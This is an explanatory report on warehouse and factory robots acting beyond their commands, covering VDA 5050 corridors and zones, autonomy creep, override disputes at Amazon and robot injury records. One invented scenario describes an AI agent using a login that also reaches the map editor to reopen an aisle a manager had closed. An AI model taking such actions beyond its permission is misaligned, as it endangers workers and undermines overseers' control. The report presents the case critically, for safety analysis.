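# Industrial and Logistics Robots Acting Beyond Their Commands: Cases, Causes and Safety Assurance

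## What does it mean for a robot to act beyond its command set?

Industrial and logistics robots are programmable machines that weld, assemble, sort, lift and carry goods in factories, warehouses and ports. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. By that definition, every robot determines some of its own actions, and the extent varies from robot to robot.

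A command set is the full list of instructions a machine's makers built it to carry out, with the permitted parameters for each. A robotic forklift's command set might include "drive to", "lift", "lower" and "charge", each with limits on speed, height or weight. Latitude is the range of choices a machine may make while carrying out a command. A robot told to "drive to dock 3" has almost no latitude if it must follow a painted line, but a good deal if it may take any clear route. Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* that most physical automation in factories and logistics is not autonomous at all, because either a person steers it or it follows a laboriously written program with little room to deviate.

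A controller can hardly act outside its command set in the literal sense, because it has no code for instructions that are not in the set. When a robot does something nobody commanded, it has usually carried out a motion incorrectly, used the latitude it had, or done something it lacked permission to do. To find out which, investigators need to know how a command reaches the robot's motors.

### From the order to the wheels

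An order such as "move pallet 12 to dock 3" starts in the warehouse management software, which records where goods are and which must leave. The command set at this layer consists of stock transactions (receive, move, pick, ship), each with an item, a place and perhaps a deadline, but no instructions for driving or avoiding obstacles. The software's vendor defines the transaction types, and the company running the warehouse adds its own locations and priorities.

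Fleet control, the central software that assigns orders and routes to a group of mobile robots, turns the transaction into a job for one vehicle. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a specification from the German car industry association VDA and the machine builders' association VDMA, describes the job as a list of points and connecting stretches, with attached actions such as picking up a load. The warehouse operator defines the routes during installation, including one-way stretches, loading stations and waiting places. Fleet control keeps the whole map and sends each robot only the stretches that robot may use. The robot never receives the restrictions themselves, so a mistake in the map can reach it as an ordinary, valid order.

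A planner on the robot turns the route into a trajectory, which is a path with timing. Line-guided robots follow a predefined path, while freely navigating robots plan their own. If fleet control sends a freely navigating robot a trajectory, however, VDA requires the robot to follow it. A site can therefore decide with each order whether the robot plans its own path. The manufacturer writes the planner, and whoever installs the robots sets the map, the speed limits and the clearances.

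The motion controller receives the trajectory as a series of target positions and speeds, compares them with the robot's actual position and speed, and corrects the difference many times a second. The manufacturer fixes which commands the controller accepts. A draft revision of the glossary, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), distinguishes the task program, which a designated programmer writes to define the specific job, from the control program, which defines what the robot can do and how it responds. After installation, only the manufacturer can modify the control program. Below the motion controller, drive electronics accept a target speed or torque for each motor and convert it into current. They accept very few commands, which the makers of the drive and the robot fix between them.

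A separate safety controller runs alongside this chain and does not process pallet orders. It reads inputs such as a laser scanner, the wheel speeds and the emergency-stop button, and it can slow the vehicle or cut power to the motors. These safety functions are parts of the control system, separate from the task program, and the failure of any one would raise the risk of injury. The manufacturer and the installer set the controller's limits. Messages from fleet control cannot replace it, and VDA warns users not to treat its interface as a safety standard.

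The same dock might also have a programmable logic controller (PLC) and a robot arm. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs; it might control the conveyor and the dock door. A robot arm has several powered joints and moves through positions set by a programmer. Even a conventional arm can have some latitude. Under what ISO calls pose-to-pose control, the programmer fixes the positions the arm must pass through but not the path between them.

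Two newer kinds of system, learned controllers and AI agents, fit this description less well. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of the written rules an ordinary controller uses. Miller gives the example of a robot that takes the instruction "pick up the banana" in place of code for grasping a soft, yellow, curved object. An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling other systems. An agent placed above the warehouse management software could issue the order for pallet 12 itself. Once a machine accepts ordinary sentences, its command set can no longer be listed and checked in full. Its makers can list the instructions they tested, but the machine will accept many more.

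### Four histories of one collision

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying pallet 12 hits a parts cart in aisle 4. The cart's top shelf juts out above the height the robot's scanner covers. Four different sequences of events, all invented for this example, could have led to the collision.

Suppose first that fleet control sends the robot down aisle 4, and the robot follows its line at the right speed, but a worker has left the cart across the line. This is a mistimed command, meaning that the machine correctly carries out a valid command while a person or object is in the way. It does not count as a departure from the command set, however serious the harm. Repairing the robot would not help, so the site has to keep carts and people off the line or detect them sooner.

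Fleet control orders the robot to stop two metres short of the cart. The wheels lock, but the robot slides past that point on spilled oil. This is faulty execution, in which the robot's motion differs from the motion commanded. ISO calls the position and orientation specified by the task program the command pose, and the one the robot achieves the attained pose. Some gap between them is normal, so it makes sense to call it a fault only when it exceeds the manufacturer's stated accuracy. Causes include worn brakes, slipping wheels, bad sensors and software errors, and the remedies are maintenance, repair and designs that tolerate a failed part.

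In another version, nothing breaks. The robot is free to choose its route, and when it meets a blockage it detours through aisle 4, which its map shows as open floor. Everyone on the shift parks carts there after lunch, but nobody has added this to the map. This is an unforeseen choice, in which a robot uses the latitude it was given to do something its designers did not expect. A technician who inspects the robot will find no fault. The people responsible have to narrow that latitude or test more of it before deployment.

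In the last version, an AI agent is in charge of clearing late orders, and the manager has closed aisle 4 for the afternoon. The agent is allowed to reassign orders but not to reopen aisles. However, its login also works in the map editor. It reopens the aisle, and fleet control sends the robot through. This is an unauthorised action, in which the machine does something it had no permission to do. The fix is to remove the login's access to the map editor, so that the agent's access matches its permission. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, explains that the two easily differ because capability belongs to the system, while permission depends on where the system works and under what oversight. For example, being able to run by itself in a warehouse does not give a robot permission to do so in a care home.

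The robot in the last case received a valid order and carried it out correctly. An investigator who examined only the robot would attribute the collision to a mistimed command. Classification has to start from a particular layer of the system, and an investigator who looks no further than the machine that did the damage may fix the wrong layer.

Whether a robot's action counts as an unforeseen choice or an unauthorised action also depends on which limits the site has written down. If someone had marked the aisle as a no-entry zone because of the lunchtime parking, the same detour would have broken a rule. A site with few written limits will therefore record few unauthorised actions, even if its robots behave no better than those elsewhere.

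A scanner that covered a greater height could have prevented three of the four collisions, regardless of why the robot was in aisle 4. In the fourth, the oil would still have kept the brakes from stopping the robot. This is a strong argument for safety functions that work whatever the cause. Finding the cause is still necessary, because otherwise the agent keeps its excessive access, and its next change may concern something a scanner cannot detect.

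### Automation, autonomy and intent

Automation and autonomy are easy to confuse. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes the international electrotechnical vocabulary, which defines the degree of automation as the proportion of a system's functions that it executes automatically. By this measure, a conveyor with no human tasks is fully automated, though it may have no freedom to choose its actions. A mobile robot that people load and unload by hand is less automated, but it may choose its own route across the hall. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) draws on a similar distinction by Kaber, who defines autonomy by three conditions, viability, independence and self-governance, rather than as a higher level of automation.

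Industry has borrowed the idea of numbered levels of autonomy from self-driving cars. In the undated opinion piece *Autonomous systems*, Gamer and Isaksson, researchers at the engineering company ABB, propose six levels based on the scope of the automated task and the role left to people.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no autonomy, though low-level automation may be extensive | Stay in control | |
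| 1 | Supports decisions or gives remote assistance | Stay in control | Software that locates vehicles in a mine |
| 2 | Takes control for limited periods, on request | Set targets and monitor | Ship's autopilot on a set route |
| 3 | Takes control in certain situations and monitors its surroundings | Confirm proposed solutions or act as fallback | Drilling in a mine, then charging explosives |
| 4 | Has full control in certain situations and learns from past actions | Supervise at most | Docking a ship |
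| 5 | Has full control in all situations | May be absent | Self-driving mining vehicle (an aspiration) |

The important distinction is between levels 2 and 3, because a person actively controls the system throughout at levels up to 2 but has at most a passive role from level 3 upward. *A Concept for Autonomous Problem-Solving in Intralogistics Scenarios* (2025), which deals with moving goods within a site, also uses a scale from 0 to 5 and reports that fully autonomous industrial systems remain largely unrealised.

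These numbers mean different things in different schemes. In *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), which has five levels running from tool assistance to self-evolution, level 3 means an agent with expertise in a whole scenario, such as fault diagnosis or production scheduling. Wiese, in *How autonomous are today's industrial systems?*, another undated ABB article, noted that industry had no settled definitions comparable to those for cars. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) still finds that robot terminology is changing faster than the standards. A single number for a whole system also hides differences between its layers. The robot with pallet 12, for example, may choose its path but not its destination.

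An autonomy level also does not measure skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that an agent with excellent test results still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an agent can also have broad permission but perform poorly. That analysis treats autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment and assumes nothing about consciousness.

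The same goes for intent. A machine can exceed its permission without wanting anything, because permission depends on what people have allowed. None of the four histories in aisle 4 requires a motive. Oil explains the slide, and a route calculation explains the detour. Even the agent that reopened the aisle needed only a goal that somebody had set, a working login and no check to stop it.

### Autonomy creep

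A robot's latitude can also widen gradually after deployment, through design changes, updates or habit, without anyone reassessing whether the whole system is still safe. This is called autonomy creep. For example, a site might start with line-guided robots. One update lets them swerve half a metre around obstacles, and a later one lets them choose between aisles. The supervisor who used to confirm each detour starts clicking through the prompts and eventually switches them off. Each step has a sensible reason, but nobody revisits the original risk assessment, which was based on robots following fixed lines.

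"Autonomy creep" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and it competes with "delegation creep." The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* uses the latter for AI tools at work. Ehstand, in *Delegation Creep*, a self-published glossary entry, applies it to robots that people give more and more tasks nobody validated them for. Autonomy creep can occur without new tasks, for example when a robot carries the same pallets to the same docks but increasingly chooses its own routes.

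*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in incidents with AI agents, describes a closely related problem, "overextension of delegated authority". Someone grants a permission for one purpose, and it stays available after conditions change because nobody renews or narrows it. Of the 44 such incidents collected, 28 fell on the side of greater autonomy, but this split doesn't measure how often any given agent oversteps.

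*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how habit gradually reduces human oversight in software security. A person begins by approving each action, moves on to watching a stream of actions, and ends by reading a summary afterwards. One reason is that people stop checking a system that is usually right, which the researchers Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts as well as novices. Another is speed, since an approval step that takes longer than the action looks like a bottleneck and somebody removes it. Speed probably matters less for a vehicle that needs minutes to cross a hall than for software that patches a flaw in seconds, although a robot waiting for approval can still block an aisle. Because this evidence comes from software, it makes creep in robots plausible but does not show how common it is.

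Developers can widen a system's latitude through explicit decisions instead of letting it creep. *ARC* would require robots to complete supervised hours, need little human intervention and show reliable fallback behaviour before they gain higher autonomy levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an industrial AI agent whose developers deliberately give it less autonomy than it could manage. It reads reports and makes recommendations, and engineers take every consequential decision, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. Individual workflows may gain autonomy later, as reliable checks become available for bounded, reversible sub-tasks. However, the plan allows these changes without a new assessment of the system's underlying capability. That comes close to creep, because each small step can pass its checks without anyone examining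 the combined result.

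## How do warehouse and factory robots come to decide more for themselves?

Engineers deliberately give a robot some of its freedom to decide, by widening the range of choices it may make and writing down the limits. The rest comes from autonomy creep after installation, as people update software, edit maps, raise speed limits and give each supervisor more robots to watch.

VDA 5050, the interface specification from the German associations VDA and VDMA, documents in unusual detail a deliberate shift of decisions to the robot. Its recent versions increasingly let fleet control leave the driving to the vehicle. The associations published the first version in 2019. In VDA's press release *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024), a BMW logistics manager calls the interface a mandatory requirement for the transport robots his company is integrating.

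### Orders and instant actions

An order lists nodes, which are points on the map, and edges, which connect them. A trip with pallet 12 might run through five nodes, A to E, along four edges, and the robot must visit them in that sequence. Fleet control marks each node and edge as released or unreleased. The robot is expected to drive the released part but may not yet enter the unreleased part, which is only a plan. If fleet control has released A, B and C, the robot stops at C unless an update arrives first. In smooth traffic, the update arrives in time and the robot drives through C without braking.

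Fleet control can change the unreleased part of a robot's route at any time, but not the released part. Wireless messages get lost or arrive late, so fleet control has to assume that the robot has already driven every stretch released to it. A cancel command exists, but VDA treats it as unreliable for the same reason.

When the network drops, the robot keeps following its order to the last released node. A robot that loses contact just after A will therefore drive to C and stop there, even if a supervisor closes the aisle in the meantime. Its own scanner can still stop it for an obstacle, but nobody can call it back by radio. Releasing a long stretch at once makes driving smoother but lengthens the distance a disconnected robot covers on old information.

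Instant actions are commands that the robot carries out immediately, outside the sequence of its order. Fleet control uses them to pause a robot, cancel its order, sound a signal or load a new map. Some do more than their names suggest. "initializePosition" overwrites the robot's stored position, so wrong coordinates will spoil every route it plans afterwards. "stopPause" ends a pause and, if the site has configured it that way, can restart a robot that someone paused with a button on the vehicle. A worker who pressed the button to free a snagged load might not expect a remote message to set the robot moving again.

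The interface also provides for refusing commands. A robot ordered to lift a load higher than its maximum must reject the order and report an error. This keeps the robot within its command set, but that set varies between machines because manufacturers may add their own actions.

### Corridors

Fleet control can let a robot on a fixed path cut a corner by defining an ellipse around a node. Inside the ellipse, the robot may leave its line, but it must be back on the line when it exits. If a pallet blocks the way, the robot waits.

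Version 2.1.0, published in August 2024, added corridors, which are strips beside the predefined path where the robot may swerve around obstacles before returning to the path. Fleet control sets the left and right widths of the corridor for each edge.

In an aisle with racks on the right, a robot's corridor might reach 0.5 m to the left of its line. If a pallet sticks out and the robot has to shift 0.4 m to the left to get past, it may do so without another message, because a corridor is normally released with the order. Version 3.0.0 also lets a site require a request for each use of the corridor. The robot must then wait on its line, in front of the pallet, until fleet control approves.

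Further along, the robot would have to shift 0.6 m to get around another pallet, which is 0.1 m more than the corridor allows. It may not pass, even if the floor beyond the boundary is empty. Once its planner determines that it cannot reach the next node, the robot must report NODE_UNREACHABLE, stop trying and wait for instructions.

The motion control software must constantly check whether the robot has crossed the corridor's boundary, which can happen if a wheel slips or the robot's position estimate jumps. If the robot has crossed it, the software must stop the robot and report the error OUTSIDE_OF_CORRIDOR. Fleet control can then call for a person, or cancel the order and send a new one with a corridor that allows the robot to move again.

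If the network fails before the robot reaches either pallet, and both stand on released edges, the robot will still swerve around the nearer one and stop at the other. If the site requires robots to request approval before swerving, it will stop at the nearer one, because VDA requires the robot to treat no answer as a refusal. If an approval expires while the robot is halfway around a pallet, by default the robot stops where it is and waits for someone to come, though a site can have it retrace its path to the line instead.

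The half-metre limit can be measured in two ways, depending on a setting. By default it applies to the robot's kinematic centre, a reference point for calculating its motion. If the robot is 0.8 m wide and the point is in the middle, its left side can reach 0.9 m from the line. A site can choose to apply the limit to the robot's outline instead, including the load. The left side is then already 0.4 m from the line when the robot drives straight, which leaves only 0.1 m for swerving, so the robot can no longer make the 0.4 m detour around the pallet. An installer who measures the aisle using one definition and configures the other will be wrong by 0.4 m.

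VDA 5050 is not a safety standard, so a person standing inside a corridor depends on the scanner and the safety controller for protection. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work on the standard, states that robots must comply with local safety standards in operation.

### Zones and self-planned paths

Version 3.0.0, dated March 2026, lets a highly autonomous robot plan its own route between waypoints, according to the announcement (VDA, 2026). The robot must follow rules that fleet control attaches to areas of the floor, called zones. Fixed paths and corridors remain available, so a site can let robots choose their routes in the storage hall but keep them on set lines near the packing tables.

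Three types of zone control whether a robot may enter an area or change its path there:

| Zone | What the robot may do | If it is inside when permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCKED | Must stay out; if it is inside anyway, it must stop and report an error | Does not apply |
| RELEASE | May enter once fleet control grants access | Stops, continues or leaves, depending on the zone's settings |
| COORDINATED_REPLANNING | May follow or switch to a path only with fleet control's approval | Stops and sends a new request |

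In a RELEASE zone, fleet control can put an expiry time on the permission or revoke it early. Because a revocation message might get lost, fleet control must keep treating the permission as valid until the robot confirms the change. In a COORDINATED_REPLANNING zone, the robot submits the exact path it proposes to drive. It may submit several alternatives at once and choose among those fleet control approves.

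Another type, the DIRECTED zone, sets a direction of travel with one of three levels of strictness. If a pallet is in the middle of a one-way aisle, a robot under SOFT should keep to the direction but may deviate, even driving back out the way it came. Under RESTRICTED, it may swerve around the pallet but never drive against the direction. Under STRICT, it must hold the direction as precisely as it technically can. Because VDA measures direction by the robot's actual movement, swerving would break this rule, so the robot has to stop.

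Sites can also discourage robots from using an area without banning them. A PENALTY zone has a factor from 0 to 1, and at 1 the robot goes through only if it can find no other feasible route. If a site used a factor of 1 for the aisle where workers leave carts after lunch, robots would still use the aisle on days when every other route is jammed, which are probably also the days when people are hurrying. To keep robots out of the aisle entirely, the site needs a BLOCKED zone.

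When rules conflict, BLOCKED overrides everything else. A trajectory sent with the order overrides a direction zone, so one-way rules do not always hold. Some robots cannot process zones at all, and others support only a few types. Each robot lists the types it supports in its factsheet, a machine-readable description of the model. For the other types, fleet control has to prevent problems through the routes it assigns.

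Freely navigating robots must also share the paths they have planned. They send a longer path covering at least the released part of the order, and a short-range path with estimated arrival times at the next few points. Fleet control can use both to manage traffic, for example by holding another robot at a junction. Outside the COORDINATED_REPLANNING zones, though, the robot chooses its path without fleet control's approval and shares it afterwards.

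All of this latitude is recorded in the settings, where anyone with access can look up how far a robot may swerve and which areas it may enter. But VDA does not assign responsibility for planning, operation, maintenance or safety among the site operator, the installer, the robot manufacturer and the fleet-control supplier. Each site must therefore decide who checks the settings when someone changes them.

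### Changes after installation

VDA 5050 lets fleet control change a robot's working conditions by message, including opening areas and changing the maximum speed. To limit confusion, the specification forbids editing a set of zones under its existing identifier, so every change produces a new set with a new identifier. Each robot also reports which sets it holds and which one is active.

But a zone set belongs to a map, not to a particular version of the map. If a site moves a packing table three metres and loads an updated map, the old zones can remain in force, and the low speed limit then covers the empty floor where the table used to be. Fleet control, and so whoever runs it, is responsible for enabling the right set.

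A small change to a speed limit can also have a disproportionately large effect, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a robot slows down by 1 metre per second every second, raising its limit from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s more than doubles its braking distance, from 0.5 m to about 1.1 m, before counting any reaction time. A well-designed safety controller will extend the scanner's protective area to match. But whoever did the risk assessment may have assumed the lower speed when judging how much room people had to step aside, and the person typing in the new limit is probably thinking about throughput.

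Software updates are harder to inspect than zones. A manufacturer might improve the path planner so that robots pass obstacles more closely and waste less time. Fleet control still sends the same orders and corridors, and the robots still obey every written limit, but they now use space that the old planner happened to leave free. People used to the old planner will expect more room than the robots now give them. An update can also reach every vehicle in the fleet overnight. If a new fault occurs once in every 1,000 days of driving per robot, a fleet of 40 will encounter it about every 25 days.

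Some updates expand the range of orders a robot will accept. A robot that cannot handle corridors must reject an order that contains one. After an update that adds the feature, it accepts the same order and may leave its line. A technician could catch this by comparing the factsheets from before and after the update. The factsheet would not show a change in how closely the planner passes obstacles, so someone has to run the robot through the same course again and measure the distance.

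Retraining a robot's learned controller raises a further problem, because the training data include the results of earlier compromises. For example, a robot may get stuck at narrow gaps, so remote operators steer it through by hand and become skilled at doing so. The manufacturer then trains the next version on the site's recordings, which contain hundreds of successful passages through narrow gaps and no collisions. The new controller learns from these to take such gaps without help, although nobody decided that the robot should drive through them unsupervised. In the recordings, a person was watching a camera each time, ready to stop the robot, and workers nearby may have stepped back when they saw it coming. Neither precaution is necessarily in place when the new controller drives.

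Assigning more robots to each supervisor can give the robots more latitude without any change to a file. Suppose each robot calls for help twice an hour and each call takes three minutes. Five robots then occupy the supervisor for 30 minutes of every hour. Ten occupy the whole hour, leaving no time for closer checks or breaks, and robots start to queue for help. The site can hire another supervisor, but it can also approve certain requests automatically or change a single setting so that robots no longer have to request corridors. Either change reduces calls and improves the figures. Because of a staffing problem, a robot that used to need a person's agreement before leaving its line can now leave without asking.

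### The dispute over overrides at Amazon

Software also gains authority when a company takes away people's power to overrule it. Amazon provides a recent example, although its software assigns people rather than robots. Business Insider reported on the software in July 2026 from internal documents and chat messages. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, one system calculates staffing plans, another recommends moving workers between areas, and a third automatically records where support staff have signed in. The planning documents set out a rollout to dozens of North American sites. The system for moving workers rechecks staffing about every three minutes, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), a newsletter summary of an earlier Business Insider report.

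At first the systems only gave advice, which managers often ignored. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports managers' complaints that the software pulled people away after brief dips in volume that would reverse within minutes, and that it didn't account for what individual workers could physically do. Some managers found workers standing idle while different systems synchronised. One asked engineers to turn the system off immediately and promised to explain later. According to newmoney's *Amazon*, a product manager agreed within minutes to disable enforcement for the time being, so the pilot had evidently gone beyond giving advice by then.

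Amazon's planners, by contrast, took the overrides as evidence that recommendations were necessary but not enough. In the documents that IT之家 quotes, they wrote that manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best model. They also argued that nobody could properly measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions, and they named enforcement as the goal for 2026. An Amazon spokesperson called the report's central premise incorrect. The spokesperson said the company was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, managers still made the final staffing decisions, and some of the quotations came from an early planning document that did not reflect the current system.

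The planners have a point about measurement. If a manager overrules the software and the shift goes well, nobody learns how it would have gone otherwise. Nor did every override reflect better knowledge of the floor. IT之家 reports that, by Amazon's own account, some sites overstaffed and hid hours by editing time records. But permanent enforcement is a drastic way to collect data. Amazon could instead enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, while leaving managers an emergency override throughout. Repeated overrides of the same recommendation at the same workstation are also good evidence that the model is missing something. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes a cycle in which managers override the software because they don't trust it, and the overrides seem to keep it from working properly.

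The case is limited evidence about robots because it rests on one outlet's reading of leaked documents, concerns staffing, and includes no injuries. The planners also wrote the goal down, so this was not a gradual shift that went unnoticed. Kamnani, in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, is just as open about a separate labour-planning tool that he built for the company's more than 100 North American sort centres, which aimed for "hands-off-the-wheel" planning. The dispute does illustrate how a company can come to treat human overrides as a defect in the system. The same argument could easily arise over fleet control, where a supervisor who keeps closing an aisle lowers the fleet's measured efficiency, while no report records the collisions that the closures prevented.

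### Drift towards the boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a reason why organisations staffed by competent people drift towards accidents. He pictured work as taking place in a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Management pushes them away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from excessive workload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest to see. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they have to be sustained because the other pressures are constant.

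Rasmussen also explained why backup protection can hide the movement. When a system has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect because the others still hold. One person's margin then depends on how much other people have already given up, and they may never have spoken to each other. His example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate decisions about the ship, harbour, loading and timetable each made sense locally, but they combined into a disaster that no single decision-maker could have foreseen.

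The aisle with the 0.5 m corridor shows how this can happen in a warehouse. If a marked walkway begins 1.2 m to the left of the line, a robot that swerves as far left as the corridor allows has its side 0.9 m from the line, which leaves a gap of 0.3 m. Every few days a pallet requires a 0.6 m detour, which is more than the corridor allows, and somebody has to walk over. So a shift leader widens the corridor to 0.7 m. The gap shrinks to 0.1 m, the calls for help stop, and nothing bad happens, partly because the scanner still halts the robot whenever anyone comes close.

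Elsewhere on the site, loose plastic wrap keeps blowing in front of the scanner and stopping the robots, so a technician narrows the protective area at the side. He expects the robots to stay close to their lines, as they did when he last looked. The shift leader is relying on the scanner and the technician on the corridor, but each has used up the margin that the other was counting on.

The technician's change is also an example of how bypassing safeguards becomes routine. People will come to see a safeguard as a fault if it stops a machine for good reason once a year and for no reason ten times a day. The first person to bypass it may feel uneasy, but a new colleague learns the bypass as the normal way of working. Bypassing a robot's safeguard widens what the robot can do in practice, even though its planner stays the same, because it now completes motions that the safety controller used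 to cut short. Telling staff not to bypass the safeguard is unlikely to work for long while the ten daily stops continue, but securing the plastic wrap would remove their reason for doing it.

Robots differ from Rasmussen's account in other respects. He described many people making small adjustments, which spread gradually and give experienced colleagues some chance to notice. A software update changes the whole fleet's behavior at once. Robots also leave better records than people do. An investigator can often recover old zone sets and corridor widths with their dates, while nobody writes down when workers began ducking under a barrier. Some changes also increase the safety margin. An update may correct a braking fault, and automatic approval may replace a tired supervisor who was already approving everything.

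A more general weakness is that the model gives no rates, so a site manager can't use it to work out how near the boundary is or how many edits are too many. After an accident, almost any series of ordinary compromises can look like drift, and nobody investigates the sites that made similar compromises without an accident. The model is therefore most useful before an accident, as a guide to where to look. Rasmussen advised making the boundary visible to the people working near it. A robot site can do this more literally than most workplaces, by displaying the remaining 0.1 m gap on the screen where the shift leader edits the corridor.

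### Management of change

To deal with drift, the chemical industry uses management of change, a procedure that requires a company to describe, assess and approve an alteration before making it. The US process safety rule for highly hazardous chemicals has required this since 1992. Beforehand, the company must set out the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also inform and train affected workers before the changed process starts up. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for another that meets the same specification.

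That rule doesn't cover warehouse robots, but the same method can be applied to them. The hard part is deciding what counts as a change. Corridor widths, zones, speed limits, scanner areas and software versions are obvious candidates. A retrained controller needs a review every time. It can look like a replacement in kind because it runs on the same hardware and does the same job, but its behaviour may differ in ways that a list of edited rules wouldn't show. Changes to the number of robots per supervisor and the right to override also count, but a software department running the reviews may miss them because they don't alter any software. European machinery law has its own, narrower test of whether a change is a "substantial modification".

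Reviewers should compare each change with the original assessment, not just with last month's settings, and someone must be responsible for tracking the total change. Suppose the site widens the corridor from 0.5 to 0.6 m, then to 0.7 m and then to 0.8 m. A reviewer who sees only one 10 cm step might well approve it, but together the steps use up the entire 0.3 m gap and bring the robot's side to the edge of the walkway.

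Temporary changes need an end date, because the person who widened a corridor for a week of building work may be on another shift when the week ends. VDA 5050 already lets a site set a robot's permission to enter a RELEASE zone to expire at a fixed time unless fleet control renews it. A site could do the same with its own settings, so that a widened corridor returns to 0.5 m on Friday unless somebody justifies keeping it wider.

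A site can install an update or retrained controller on a few vehicles first and compare their stops, detours and clearances with those of the rest. This should catch common problems but will probably miss rare ones. Two robots running for two weeks provide 28 robot-days, and a fault that occurs once in 1,000 robot-days has roughly a 3 per cent chance of appearing in that time. The site therefore also needs a quick way to restore the old version and needs to keep monitoring the vehicles after the rollout is complete.

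The pressures that Rasmussen described also affect management of change. If a review takes a week and the blocked aisle is costing money today, people will avoid the review by calling the change something else. Small changes therefore need a fast process. The risk assessment could establish in advance that any corridor up to 0.5 m is acceptable in that aisle. The software could then let the shift leader choose any width up to that limit and require a second signature for anything wider. The shift leader could deal with most pallets on the spot. A request for 0.6 m would go to someone who knows where the walkway is, and who may decide that it is better to stop leaving pallets there.

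## What do injury records show about robots acting outside their commands?

In most of the deaths and injuries that researchers have traced to workplace robots, the robot appears to have made an ordinary, commanded movement while somebody was in the way. Clear departures from the command set are rare in the records. This is weaker evidence than it seems that robots stay within their commands, because the people who write injury reports seldom note what the robot was supposed to be doing at the time.

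### The main counts

US injury statistics have no code for robots, so researchers search the written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot" or "driverless" and then read the results. Layne (2023) did this in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, using the national census of work deaths, which draws on death certificates, news reports and government files.

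*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which are limited to injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also covers much less severe injuries, and 85 per cent of its claims involved no more than a week off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses accident reports from South Korea's labour ministry and national safety agency.

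| Study | Records | Period | Cases | Type of robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US work deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 stationary, 7 mobile |
| Sanders and colleagues | US severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | 54 stationary, 23 mobile |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 stationary, 64 mobile, 75 unclear |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean reports of injured operators | 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Not given |

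European figures are more limited. *Robot hazards* (Kirschgens et al., 2018) cites a 2013 work for the claim that Germany registers more than 100 accidents with industrial robots every year, but gives no breakdown.

These numbers are weak evidence of a trend. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years of his period and 22 in the next 13, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has probably fallen, although worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the number of robots in American factories. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by about half between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate a rate because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every firm.

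The totals also depend heavily on what researchers count as a robot accident. According to ISHN, a trade magazine for safety managers, NIOSH researchers had earlier searched the same census of deaths and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne found 20 fewer over a period two years longer. He discarded cases in which "robot" described only the dead person's usual job, which may explain part of the gap. He also believes he missed some deaths because his search terms left out words such as "manipulator" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot). Because the totals are so small, a few decisions about borderline cases could create or remove a trend.

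### Unexpected by whom?

Accident reports often describe a robot as having moved unexpectedly, but this may mean only that the worker did not expect the movement. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield et al., 2020) summarises a study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal. In most of the robot accidents, the robot moved against a worker inside its working area, and the study describes the movement as unexpected "from worker's point of view".

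The distinction matters because a waiting robot can look switched off. Suppose an arm stands still until a sensor detects the next part. A worker reaches in to straighten a part and sets off the sensor, and the arm swings across, exactly as its program requires. The worker has no warning, but the programmer could have predicted the movement precisely, so it counts here as a mistimed command.

The tasks people were doing when they died fit this explanation. Layne found that in 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of work for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs bring people close to a robot that has stopped but may still have power. If the jam or dirty sensor is the only thing keeping it still, fixing the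 problem sets the robot moving.

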